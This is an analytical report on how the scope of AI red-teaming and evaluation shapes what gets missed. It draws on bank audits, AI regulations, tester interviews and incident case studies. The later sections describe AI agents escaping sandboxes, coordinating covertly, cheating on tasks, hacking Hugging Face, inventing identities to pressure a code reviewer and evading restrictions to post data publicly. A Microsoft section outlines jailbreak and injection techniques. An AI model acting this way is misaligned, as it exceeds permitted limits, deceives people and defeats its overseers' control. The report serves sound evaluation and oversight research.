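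Suppose a red team tests the office assistant in a chat window and reports no serious failures. Under a rule like ISA 705, the team would have to add "except for the assistant's use of email, which we could not test". If email was the main way the assistant could cause harm, the team could not give an overall verdict. When a report lists no exclusions, readers can't tell whether the team tested email and found nothing or had no mailbox to test.

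Some AI evaluators already do something similar. Apollo's decision not to give a formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 was close to a disclaimer, and Transluce can declare that OpenAI's restrictions affected its conclusions. A general rule would make this less awkward when the company controls the evaluator's future access.

But the auditor knows there is stock to count, because the retailer's accounts include a figure for it. A red team has no comparable statement of everything a model can do, and no rule can provide one. Although the team can disclose that the developer refused to give it a mailbox, it can't disclose that it overlooked a danger nobody had thought of.

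### Euler Finance: ten audits and one missing check

Euler Finance was a cryptocurrency lending service built from smart contracts, which are programs that hold and move money automatically. In March 2023 an attacker took about $197 million from it and later returned most of the money. Six firms had carried out ten audits of Euler's code over the previous two years.

The attacker exploited a function called donateToReserves, which let users give part of their deposits to the service's reserves. Euler checked that a user's remaining deposits still covered their debts after a withdrawal, but not after a donation. The attacker borrowed heavily, donated deposits until the account was insolvent, and then used a second account to take over the debt and collateral at the discount Euler offered for clearing bad debts. The discount was large enough for the attacker to make a profit.

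Euler had added the function in July 2022, so audits that finished earlier could not have covered it. Omniscia, one of the six firms, said after the attack that the function had never been in the scope of its audits. But Sherlock, which combined audits with insurance, had assigned the change to a reviewer called WatchPug. Sherlock acknowledged that this review had missed the flaw and agreed to pay a claim of $4.5 million.

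Omniscia and the earlier auditors therefore missed the flaw because of the scope of their reviews, not their skill. WatchPug's review did include the function, so it must have missed the flaw through a lack of skill, attention or time.

The number of audits made Euler look much safer than it was. Suppose an auditor who reads a function like this one has a 70% chance of noticing the missing check. If ten auditors read it independently, the chance that all of them miss it is

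0.3^10 ≈ 0.000006,

or about 6 in a million. If only one reads it, the chance is 30%. Anyone who counted ten audits as ten chances to find the flaw would have been wrong by a factor of about 50,000.

The two kinds of failure have different remedies. To avoid the failure of scope, Euler would have needed either to have each auditor check the final version or to keep a list of which audit covered which change. A wider scope would not have helped WatchPug, but a second reviewer of the same change might have. That reviewer could also have missed the flaw, since nobody reported it in time even though the code was public for about eight months before the attack and Euler offered a bounty of up to $1 million.

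AI developers can create the same gap by changing a system after outsiders have tested it, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.5's safeguards. When a failure surfaces later, investigators can ask whether the testers were allowed to examine the part that failed, in the version that failed, and whether they did. If the terms ruled it out, the miss was a failure of scope. If the testers examined that part and saw nothing wrong, more access of the same kind would probably not have helped. The testers may also have been free to look but spent their time elsewhere, and readers can't distinguish this from a failure of skill if the report records only the permitted scope.

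### What the AI rules require

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is the most detailed of the current rules for AI. Developers can sign it to show they meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. Under the code, developers of the most capable models must assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They must also look for other serious risks. The code sets a period of at least 20 business days for most evaluations, a third of the minimum for banks.

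Its terms on access are much looser. Charnock and colleagues point out that the code calls for "appropriate" access without specifying what that means. Such access may follow "best practice", "the state of the art" or "more innovative" processes, which Charnock and colleagues match to their own three access levels. On that reading, both black-box access with minimal information and full white-box access could count as appropriate. The European Commission has not adopted the researchers' scale, so a developer can defend a different reading.

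The code calls for outside evaluators to take part, with two exceptions. A developer may do without them if its model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already gone through the process, or if the developer searched early for qualified evaluators and could not appoint any. The developer initially judges whether either exception applies.

AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's checklist of minimum conditions, requires "sufficient technical access to assess the specific system characteristics being evaluated". The access required therefore depends on the agreed subject of the evaluation. If the subject is an assistant's answers in conversation, a chat window may be enough, and the evaluator could meet the access condition in full without testing the assistant's use of email. AEF-1 can prevent a developer from commissioning a study of deception and then withholding what the evaluators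 need to detect it, but only if both sides have chosen to follow the standard.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, including how they use third parties to assess those risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must also disclose how far outside evaluators were involved, but the law does not require them to hire any. It defines catastrophic risk in terms of single incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, which excludes small harms spread over many users.

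Federal standards work leaves even more open. NIST's *Proposed Zero Draft*, the US standards agency's outline for an international standard on AI testing, is not expected to prescribe particular methods. NIST also says it will have no more influence over the final standard than an ordinary contributor.

| Rule | What it fixes | What it leaves to the developer |
|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Four risks to assess; at least 20 business days for most evaluations; outside evaluators, with exceptions | Which other risks to include; how much access is "appropriate"; whether an exception applies |
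| AEF-1 | Enough access for the agreed subject | Whether to follow the standard; the subject, in negotiation with the evaluator |
| California's law | Publication of a framework and of outside evaluators' involvement | Whether to hire evaluators, and on what terms |
| NIST outline | No particular test | Scope, access and time |

None of these rules lets an outside body reject the scope before testing begins, as a bank's regulator can. The AI Act allows the European Commission to evaluate a general-purpose model itself, but that is a separate investigation and does not change the terms a developer offers its own evaluators.

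### Can AI developers borrow the banks' method?

In *From Firewalls to Frontiers*, Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025) argue that AI red-teaming should become a specialised branch of security red-teaming and adopt its formal rules of engagement. They draw on a review of 99 papers on AI red teams and 69 on conventional ones. None of the AI papers reported a pre-engagement stage, in which the parties agree on aims and limits. Some of those teams may have agreed on terms but left them out of their papers, so readers could not learn what they were. None of the conventional teams reported attacking an AI component.

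The banks' method depends on a list of critical functions, which makes it harder to transfer to general-purpose AI models. DORA counts a function as critical if its failure would seriously harm the firm's finances, the continuity of its services or its ability to meet its legal duties. A bank can list nearly all of these functions because it designed its services and runs them every day. A general-purpose model has no fixed set of services. The same model may write software and advise patients, and customers find uses that its developer never planned.

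Sinha and colleagues note that conventional red teams mainly consider harm to the organisation that owns the system, while an AI model can harm its users or help someone attack a third party. A developer that listed only the functions critical to its own business would leave out much of this harm. Investigators also have less threat intelligence on some AI dangers. They can study years of attacks on banks, but they have far fewer real cases of a model working against its developer.

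Sinha and colleagues acknowledge the opposing view that AI differs so much from other software that the wrong structure would hold the field back. They reply that attackers look for the easiest way in, whether or not it involves AI. Their reply is convincing for the office assistant, where the weakness lies in the connection between the model and the mailbox. It is less convincing for a model that deceives its developer during training, because no attacker is looking for a way in.

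A developer could use parts of the banks' method without a complete list of uses and dangers. It could give a written reason for each known use or danger that it leaves out, and have someone else approve the scope. It could also give testers a leg-up when they get stuck and let an outside organisation write the threat scenarios, with one reserved for a danger that is not on the list. These steps would have shown that the mailbox was left out, but they would not reveal a use that neither the developer nor the approver had thought of.

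The method works better for the developer's own organisation than for the model. Training, storage of model weights, monitoring of internal agents and release decisions are known activities that a company can list, much as a bank lists payments and deposits. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) have auditors assess companies' safety and security practices. For such an audit, a regulator could require a full list of internal uses and a reason for each one the auditors will not examine.

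The length of bank tests would be harder to copy for AI models. A bank can spend most of a year on one test because its main services will probably still be running when the results arrive. METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol and Apollo's test of GPT-6 Astra were only about three months apart, so a 12-week test of one model could end just as its successor appeared. An AI company's monitoring and security practices probably change more slowly, which makes a long test of them more useful.

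## Surveys of test coverage and interviews with testers

The rules for AI let developers decide most of the scope of testing, so it matters what they choose to test and publish. In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025), Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues examined these choices across seven categories of AI's effects on society. They read 186 reports that developers published when releasing a model, and 248 later sources such as papers and leaderboards, 211 of them produced entirely by outsiders. They scored each report from 0 to 3 in each category: 0 for leaving the category out, 1 for a vague mention, 2 for a concrete result, and 3 for a result with enough detail for readers to interpret it.

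Developers' reports scored an average of 0.77, and outsiders' evaluations scored 2.64. The quarterly scores for the 186 release reports average about 0.56, so the 0.77 presumably includes developers' later reports. The sampling widens the gap. Reuel and colleagues searched for outside studies by category, so a paper on bias was included because it measured bias, whereas a release report scored zero for every category it omitted. They also kept only peer-reviewed papers, which usually explain their methods. The comparison is therefore better evidence that developers leave subjects out than that outsiders run better tests.

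Averaging the quarterly scores of the release reports by year gives these figures:

| Subject | 2022 (17 models) | January to September 2025 (47 models) |
|---|---|---|
| Environmental costs | 1.71 | 0.23 |
| Sensitive content, such as hate speech | 1.12 | 0.81 |
| Bias and stereotypes | 0.94 | 0.57 |
| Unequal performance across groups | 0.94 | 0.68 |
| Financial costs | 0.65 | 0.36 |
| Working conditions of data labellers and moderators | 0.35 | 0.06 |
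| Privacy | 0.18 | 0.23 |

Scores fell in every category except privacy, which was already close to zero. Some of the fall could be because different developers were releasing models, but Reuel and colleagues also found declines within companies. Meta, for example, reported its bias tests in detail for its early Llama models and only vaguely for its most recent one. The decline was not steady, and the average bias score rose from 0.32 to 1.09 between the second and third quarters of 2025.

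In ten interviews with people from model developers, one interviewee said that their company downplayed bias in the current political climate. Another said that companies leave out environmental figures because they don't want to look bad. A missing result can therefore mean that nobody ran the test or that the company ran it and didn't publish the result. Outsiders can fill some of these gaps by testing the model, but they can't work out what a company paid its moderators.

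Reuel and colleagues excluded reports by AISI, METR and Apollo Research, which mostly concern other dangers, such as biological weapons. The falling scores might partly reflect a shift of effort away from bias and towards those dangers, but the study has no data to confirm or rule this out.

### Where testers get their lists

For *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026), Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues interviewed 22 people who build or reuse collections of test prompts. They found 107 candidates, mainly through an index of research papers and Hugging Face, a website where developers share models and data. They ranked them by the popularity of their work and invited 76. Fifteen of the 22 participants were PhD students, and only three of the 16 industry practitioners invited took part. The results therefore describe academic researchers better than hired red teams.

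Twenty of the 22 testers thought of red-teaming as a search through an enormous number of possible prompts, and some named coverage as a main aim. But 19 worked only with single-turn prompts, so they could not find failures that need a long conversation.

Ten interviewees reused existing datasets, and often adopted the datasets' categories of harm as well. One of those who drew prompts from AdvBench chose mostly requests for illegal advice, considering them more serious than fake news about celebrities. Another used OpenAI's moderation tool to pick out hostile prompts, then kept only those whose answers a second program classified as harmful.

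Each of these steps can remove a danger from the test, but none can add one. If the original dataset has no prompts about self-harm, a sample from it will have none either, and filtering the sample cannot add any. A red team that later uses the filtered set may test every prompt carefully and still learn nothing about self-harm, because of a choice someone else made years earlier.

Testers who build a new dataset avoid inheriting earlier choices but must make their own. One team writing prompts about social stigma gathered examples from people and papers, then kept only the stigmas that seemed reasonable to the team and to people living in the United States. Another interviewee collected real users' attempts to manipulate a chatbot, then sorted them into six kinds of risk. Sorting after collection can reveal a risk that nobody had listed, but the result depends on the sorter's judgement.

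None of the 22 interviewees had worked on red-teaming with experts outside computer science. One of them pointed out that a machine cannot reliably judge whether instructions for making poison gas are accurate, and that this takes a professional.

### Instructions, pay and confidentiality

The best evidence about testers whom companies hire or invite comes from *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest* (Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, 2025), a report from the research institute Data & Society and the AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance (ARVA). The researchers interviewed 26 people from industry, government, universities and elsewhere, and observed three public events. They recruited through their own networks and asked interviewees to suggest others, so the sample may favour people who share the researchers' concerns. Most of the interviews took place between August and December 2023, before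 the embedded pilots of 2026.

The organisers of an exercise usually wrote its instructions. The 2023 DEF CON event, for example, gave participants 21 categories of harm. An industry practitioner whom Singh and colleagues call Paras found such lists useful for checking known problems, but said that people "often lean back on that list" even when organisers encourage them to look beyond it.

Paras also said that when a finding fits no category, colleagues resist making a policy from one example, so someone has to find more. If the harm has no label yet, the company has to define one, which Paras called an "excruciatingly long" process. Fixing an unlisted danger can therefore take a long time even after a tester has found it.

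Practitioners also named things their exercises could not test. David, who audits algorithms, wanted a second evaluation after release, because testers who are trying to break a product do not use it the way people do every day. Jasmine, who works on AI safety at a company, said customers can train a model further on their own data, and she cannot see or control the result. Her team runs a full red-team exercise only for major releases, because testing every small change would cost too much and slow development.

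Because of confidentiality agreements, contracted testers often decided not to tell the company about a safety issue. They might want to speak or write about it publicly later, and feared that doing so would break the agreement if they had reported it first. Those who did report their findings rarely learned what the company had done about them.

Pay can affect how testers search for risks. When Anthropic paid online workers to complete conversations with a model, some wrote a template that asked for an insulting term for a group, then changed only the group and the first letter of the insult. This let them finish more tasks and earn more, but they tested little that was new. Philip, an academic who studies AI policy, suggested that governments and foundations should help pay testers. That would reduce the conflict of interest that arises when developers pay the people testing their models,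 although the developer would still control access to the model.

Measurements support some of this testimony. Experiments have shown how a list diverts attention, and Anthropic's researchers could see the templates in their data. The effect of confidentiality agreements is harder to measure, because findings that testers keep to themselves leave no record.

### Microsoft's threat model

Microsoft's AI red team described its own work in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025). By October 2024 the team had carried out more than 80 operations on over 100 products. It began in 2018 by testing for conventional security flaws and attacks on older kinds of machine learning. As models learned to process images and sound and to use other software, the team began testing for new risks.

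From this experience the team developed a template for describing any failure. It lists the system, the person who sets off the failure, the methods, the weakness that makes the failure possible, and the impact. Testers start with the impact, asking what harm the product could do where people will use it, and then work backwards to how that harm could happen.

The person in the template can be an ordinary user with no bad intentions. In one operation, testers played users who were grieving or thinking of harming themselves, to see how a chatbot would respond. In another, they asked an image generator for scenes such as a secretary talking to a boss, generated 50 images per prompt, and recorded the gender of the people shown. A threat model that required an attacker would have excluded both tests.

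Bullwinkel and colleagues argue for testing whole products because attackers can combine weaknesses in different parts. In one operation, testers wrote prompts in a less common language to discover the product's internal functions. They then used hidden instructions to make the product write a program that called those functions, and ran the program to extract users' private data. In another operation, a flaw outside the AI model, in an outdated video component, let an attacker reach the service's internal resources by uploading a malicious file.

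The team also tests bare models. One model that could read images usually refused illegal requests when they were typed, but often complied when the testers placed the same instructions over a picture.

The team also leaves some tests out on purpose. If a small model cannot understand encoded text, the team sees little point in attacking it with encoded instructions. This saves time, but if the team underestimates the model, it will skip an attack that would have worked.

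Microsoft chose which cases to publish, so the cases are good evidence that such failures exist but poor evidence of how common the failures are. To measure the benefit of testing products, the team would have to report how many of its findings also appeared when it tested the model alone.

### Three proposals for a better scope

Many critics agree that red teams concentrate too much on the bare model, but they disagree about what to do instead. Sinha and colleagues want stricter threat models, in which a red team describes a particular attacker, with goals, resources and methods based on evidence from real attacks, and sticks closely to that description. The team would concentrate on weaknesses that attackers are likely to exploit and that would do the most damage. Sinha and colleagues note that jailbreak research often ignores easier ways to get the same result, such as finding the forbidden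 information with a web search.

Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, want to widen the scope to the organisation and its setting. Their red team would examine seven stages of a system's life, from the first idea to its retirement. At the first stage it would ask whether the problem needs AI, and at the last it would check what happens to stored data and to users who must switch to another system. Policy experts, ethicists and specialists in the field where the system will be used would join the technical staff, who would still test the model.

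Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues (2025) argue in *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* that members of the public should do some of the testing, partly because in-house teams can favour the developer's categories of harm over those users would choose.

The table applies each proposal to the office assistant. The last two columns are predictions, since none of the three papers compares its proposal with the others.

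| Proposal | Would probably find | Could easily miss |
|---|---|---|
| Sinha and colleagues: realistic attackers | A criminal's email that makes the assistant send out company data | An accident that happens while the assistant works for a well-meaning employee |
| Majumdar and colleagues: the whole organisation | That nobody is responsible for reading the assistant's error reports | A rare wording that gets past the filter |
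| Kennedy and colleagues: public testers | Bad advice in a language that the developer's staff do not speak | A flaw that testers can find only with access to internal systems |

The first proposal is weak because past attacks are a poor guide to new dangers. In September 2025 Sinha and colleagues wrote that misaligned AI systems, which act against their developers' intentions, seemed to pose very little risk or had misbehaved only in artificial scenarios, though they added that the concern might grow. OpenAI's Hugging Face incident followed in 2026. A team ranking dangers by the evidence available in 2025 would probably have put this one near the bottom. Sinha and colleagues allow speculative threat models and recommend tests for rare failures, but a client with little money may well cut those first. Microsoft's template is as specific as the threat models Sinha and colleagues want, but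 it doesn't require an attacker.

In an engagement of fixed length, a wider scope leaves less time for each stage. If a team divides 40 hours equally among seven stages, each gets less than six hours, which would have been too short for AISI's seven-hour jailbreak. Majumdar and colleagues offer no new data, and they acknowledge that coordinating so many departments would be difficult and that methods from computer security may not transfer well to AI systems. Two of the three researchers belong to ARVA, which helped to produce the interview study by Singh and colleagues, so the similar criticisms in the two works are not independent.

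Kennedy and colleagues describe three red-team exercises from late 2024 but do not report how many failures the participants found. Several of them work for Humane Intelligence, the nonprofit that helped run all three. The first exercise was open to any adult living in the United States and enrolled 457 people, who tried to make AI systems give harmful meal advice, plan faulty trips and reveal film spoilers. For the second, the organisers chose participants from the 30 highest scorers in the first and gave them six categories of risk from an existing list. These two exercises changed who did the testing more than they changed who chose the questions. The third, run with Singapore's media regulator, looked for bias across nine countries and languages, and its local participants had knowledge that the developers probably lacked.

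Interviews by Singh and colleagues suggest what local knowledge can add to testing. A student at DEF CON asked a model about her small home town in India and got only a general answer. An expert on AI governance objected, however, that people without training in testing produce results of doubtful validity. Local knowledge can still help, because a resident is well placed to notice a wrong answer about the town, though a trained tester is better at working out how often similar answers fail.

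Public testing also depends on the developer's consent if participants need more than ordinary access. In the second exercise, the models' owners had applied to take part, so a company worried about what the public might find could decide not to apply.

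## Failures that surfaced outside the tested scope

When an AI system fails in public, people usually ask why nobody tested for the problem. Answering that requires finding out what the developer tested, what happened, which term of the scope explains the miss, and whether a wider scope would plausibly have caught it. OpenAI's cases are the easiest to examine because it has published long accounts of its own failures. This does not mean OpenAI fails more often than other developers.

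### GPT-4o and flattery

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to the GPT-4o model in ChatGPT that made it noticeably sycophantic. The model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. By Sunday 27 April the company could see the problem, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*.

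The update had passed many tests. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists checks of the model's mathematics, coding, and personality, and of its responses to harmful requests from malicious users and to questions about suicide and health. Experienced staff chatted with the model in what the company calls "vibe checks". A small number of users tried it in an A/B test, which compares reactions to two versions. None of these tests measured sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk and researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance.

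OpenAI missed the sycophancy because the safety tests that could block a release mostly concerned direct harm by a malicious user, whereas sycophancy harms users with no bad intentions. The A/B test measured whether users liked the model, and people often like flattery. The update had also introduced users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a training signal, and OpenAI thinks this and other changes together weakened the signal that had kept sycophancy in check. The training and the A/B test were therefore both biased toward responses users like, so a larger test would only have made the company more confident in the wrong conclusion.

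A direct test would probably have caught the problem. For example, testers could have presented a bad plan once as the user's own and once as a stranger's, then compared the model's opinions of it.

Scope explains only part of the failure. Some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off, but they were mostly worried about its tone and style and did not recognize these as signs of sycophancy. OpenAI weighed their comments against the good test scores and released the update, which it later called "the wrong call". It now includes sycophancy in its release tests and says that testers' judgement can block a release even when the test scores are good.

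### Long conversations

In February 2023 Microsoft added a chatbot based on GPT-4 to its Bing search engine. Microsoft's *The new Bing* (2023) describes months of testing before the launch. Red teams attacked the bare model from late summer 2022 and then the product, in many rounds, while other testers looked for faults without attacking it.

Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge*, published after a week of public preview, reported that the chatbot could become repetitive or adopt an unintended tone in sessions of 15 or more questions. In a column reprinted by the NZ Herald, Kevin Roose of the New York Times recounts spending more than two hours discussing existential questions with it. Microsoft responded by limiting the number of exchanges in each session.

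Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, told Roose that such things "would be impossible to discover in the lab". But Fortune (2023) reported that an earlier version had sent similarly hostile messages to a user in India months before. That exchange partly supports Scott because it also happened outside a lab, but a tester could ask 15 questions in an afternoon. Microsoft probably missed the problem because it had too narrow an idea of how people would use a search engine. The company admitted that it had not fully envisioned people chatting with Bing for entertainment. If its red team did hold long conversations and saw nothing wrong, the cause was a lack of skill or luck rather than the scope of the tests.

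The same weakness had more serious consequences in ChatGPT. In August 2025, OpenAI published *Helping people when they need it most* after what it called heartbreaking cases of people using ChatGPT in acute crises. The company said its safeguards can become less reliable as a conversation gets longer. The model might correctly suggest a suicide hotline at first but, after many messages, give an answer that its training should have prevented.

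OpenAI has since added several tests. In *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025), it described a new set of long conversations, chosen because models were likely to fail on them, and estimated that its latest models were over 95% reliable in longer conversations. It also added emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to its standard tests. That November, the GPT-5.1 system card described test conversations that were typically very long and included bad replies from earlier models. These tests show whether a new model can recover from a bad start, but because the earlier replies are fixed, they don't show whether the new model would have made the same mistakes.

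OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) describes a further step, in which a simulated user responds to whatever the model writes. The score is the percentage of individual replies that follow the rules, which can make long conversations look safer than they are. If 99% of replies comply and failures are independent, the share of 50-reply conversations with at least one bad reply is

1 − 0.99^50 ≈ 39%.

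The share would be lower if bad replies came in clusters.

In May 2026, OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* added tests of risks that become clear only over several separate conversations. Safe responses in long conversations about suicide and self-harm improved by 50%, but OpenAI gave no starting rate, so readers cannot tell how often the model still fails.

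A wider scope would probably have revealed the weakness in ChatGPT earlier. OpenAI's October test could detect it, since it showed that a newer model's safeguards held up better over long conversations than an older one's. Microsoft had published its warning about long sessions with a product built on OpenAI's model more than two and a half years before that test.

### The intrusion at Hugging Face

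In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring the hacking ability of several models with ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks. It had turned off the safeguards it uses in its products to measure the models' full ability. The AI agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access, but they got past these restrictions and broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the attack mainly to attempts to cheat on the tasks. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that roughly 1,200 agents communicated on an improvised message board and about 700 took part in the attack.

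Soon after disclosing the incident on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) explained that a research model it never intended to release drove most of the activity. Release tests mainly check whether a finished product is safe for customers, but this model had no customers and was running without the product's protections. When OpenAI later restored ChatGPT's usual software and instructions, the models' tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym tasks could fall more than 100-fold. A test of the product could therefore have been accurate and reassuring without examining the danger inside the company.

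The target explains why release tests missed this danger, but OpenAI's monitoring had a similar gap. Automated monitors read the models' reasoning during many training runs and most internal coding work, but not during these evaluations. OpenAI says its monitors, as of late August, would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The company had studied the incident by then, and the July version might have done worse.

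OpenAI could also have tested what its models do when a task seems impossible. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any of them, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as a solved one.

Wider monitoring might still have failed, because staff did not act on the warnings they already had. In late May, an internal team saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert, and responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run. On-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) highlighted that decision. After an outage on 4 July, OpenAI made repairs and resumed cyber evaluations on 7 July. In its technical report, OpenAI says the leaders handling the outage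 did not understand the message board's significance.

The scope of the outside inquiry makes these decisions hard to assess. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. Wijk and colleagues spent six days on site, and their terms excluded the earlier incidents in training, OpenAI's own investigation and its planned fixes. They could explain much of the agents' behaviour, but the public still depends on OpenAI to explain why its staff let the run continue in June.

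Another internal failure that year caused much less harm. OpenAI had told a model built for very long tasks to post its results only to Slack, but the model also posted them publicly on GitHub. It spent about an hour finding a way past its restrictions, whereas earlier models had given up, so a half-hour test would probably have missed the failure. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) says existing tests had not captured such failures. Only a limited group was using the model, under monitoring, so staff could pause access, build tests from what they had seen, add safeguards and restore access. OpenAI deliberately left those safeguards off during the ExploitGym runs.

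### When the test itself causes harm

In late July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute tested seven models on simulated computer networks. It gave them internet access to download tools and disabled the developers' filters against hacking. In 10 of the 122 runs, agents acted against real people and organisations. UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) counts 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented identities to pressure the person reviewing it. The reviewer refused, and the institute found no evidence of resulting harm.

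Mythos 5 misbehaved in nine of its 43 runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in one of 35. The other five models had 44 runs in total, or about nine each, which is too few to rule out similar misbehavior. A model with the same rate as Mythos 5 would have no incidents in nine runs about 12% of the time.

The rules of engagement listed the simulated networks that agents could attack and several systems they could not, but did not explain how agents could use the open internet. According to the institute's technical report, quoted in Schneier on Security's *Harvard's Schneier Praises UK AISI's Evaluation of Frontier AI's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), clearer instructions might have prevented the behaviour, but the need for them "was not clear in advance".

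The Hugging Face attack suggests that better instructions would not be enough. Some agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was probably outside their permitted scope, and then joined it. AI agents don't face the dismissal or prosecution that human testers risk when they break the rules of engagement. UK AISI is therefore adding technical limits on internet access and introducing monitoring that can block actions during a run. It admits that it accepted the risk of open access with earlier models and did not reconsider soon enough as models improved.

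In another incident, the security company Irregular told models that they had no internet access, but a configuration error gave them access. The name of an invented target happened to match a real web address, and a model broke into the real site, apparently mistaking it for part of the exercise. The written scope was clear, but the test environment did not match it. OpenAI (2026) responded to both incidents by promising to review how it agrees with outside testers on scope, internet access and stopping conditions.

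The institute set out to measure hacking ability, but because the test's terms were loose, it also obtained its clearest real-world evidence of unprompted deception by AI agents. A sealed network would have protected the public but might have hidden this behaviour. A simulated internet with invented projects and reviewers could preserve some of the evidence without involving real people, provided the models did not recognise it as a simulation.

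### Warnings about Grok

Testing more widely does little good if managers ignore the results. In January 2026, after widespread criticism, xAI stopped its chatbot Grok from creating sexualised images of real people (Bloomberg, *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People*, 2026). Security teams at X, the social network where many people used Grok, had repeatedly warned managers that its AI tools could produce sexual images of children or celebrities, according to heise online's *Media report*. For most of 2025, xAI's safety team had only two or three people.

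*Elon Musk's xAI mission tried to boost users*, a Washington Post investigation by Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin, is the source of these claims and relied partly on insiders. Dodds repeats the allegations in The Independent and adds that xAI allegedly weakened its safeguards to make Grok more popular. The three articles are therefore one body of evidence, and the insiders may have had grievances. If their account is right, the company already knew about the danger. Managers would probably have ignored another warning from a longer red-team exercise, unless its terms also gave someone the power to delay the release.

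### Hindsight and missing incidents

It is fairer to judge a missed failure by what warning the developer or tester could have had at the time than by hindsight. Once a failure is public, anyone can name the test that would have caught it, so nearly every miss looks like a scoping error.

| Failure | Earlier warning | How long before |
|---|---|---|
| Bing's hostile replies (February 2023) | Similar messages to a user in India | Months |
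| GPT-4o's flattery (April 2025) | Testers' unease, and earlier discussions of sycophancy | Before release |
| ChatGPT's weaker safeguards in long conversations (acknowledged August 2025) | Bing's behaviour in long sessions | Two and a half years |
| Hugging Face intrusion (July 2026) | Message board seen in May; security alert in June | Six weeks; two weeks |
| Unsanctioned actions in the UK test (from 25 July 2026) | OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face intrusion | Four days |

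The case for blaming the scope is strongest for long conversations, because OpenAI had years to act on a public warning about a similar product. It is weakest for the UK test, because four days is little time to redesign an evaluation, and because the Hugging Face agents had broken out of a restricted environment, while the institute had given its own agents internet access on purpose.

Even this comparison is biased by hindsight, since it leaves out the warnings that proved harmless. Suppose a company receives 200 alerts a year like the one on 27 June, and four of them precede serious incidents. Those four look obvious afterwards, but staff who stopped a run for every alert would stop 50 runs for each serious incident. That might be reasonable when the possible harm is an attack on another company. To judge the June decision, outsiders would need to know how many similar alerts had been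 harmless. OpenAI's own accounts differ slightly. Its technical report says that early signals "could have" led to an earlier response, while its blog post of the same day says they "should have".

Not For Private Gain (2026), a group that monitors OpenAI's restructuring, argues that the published details strongly suggest the attack was foreseeable and avoidable. This is convincing for the restart on 7 July, when OpenAI had just found that agents had taken over an internal system, but less so for late May, when staff would have had to predict an attack on another company from some strange messages. OpenAI has since adopted a rule that does not depend on such foresight, under which responders to the most severe alerts should pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

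Failures that testing prevents are much harder to study, because they leave no incident to examine. Zico Kolter, who chairs OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, testified that the committee had twice formally requested model delays and had caused other delays by asking for more information. Not For Private Gain reports this testimony but notes that the reasons for the delays remain unknown. The delays may have prevented serious failures or postponed safe releases. A list of public incidents therefore cannot show how often a well-chosen scope succeeds, or which developer chooses its scope best.

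Developers could make later judgements fairer by keeping a dated record of the tests they considered and rejected, with a reason for each, as banks do for their omissions. After a failure, investigators could check whether anyone had proposed the missing test and count how many other rejected tests concerned dangers that never appeared.
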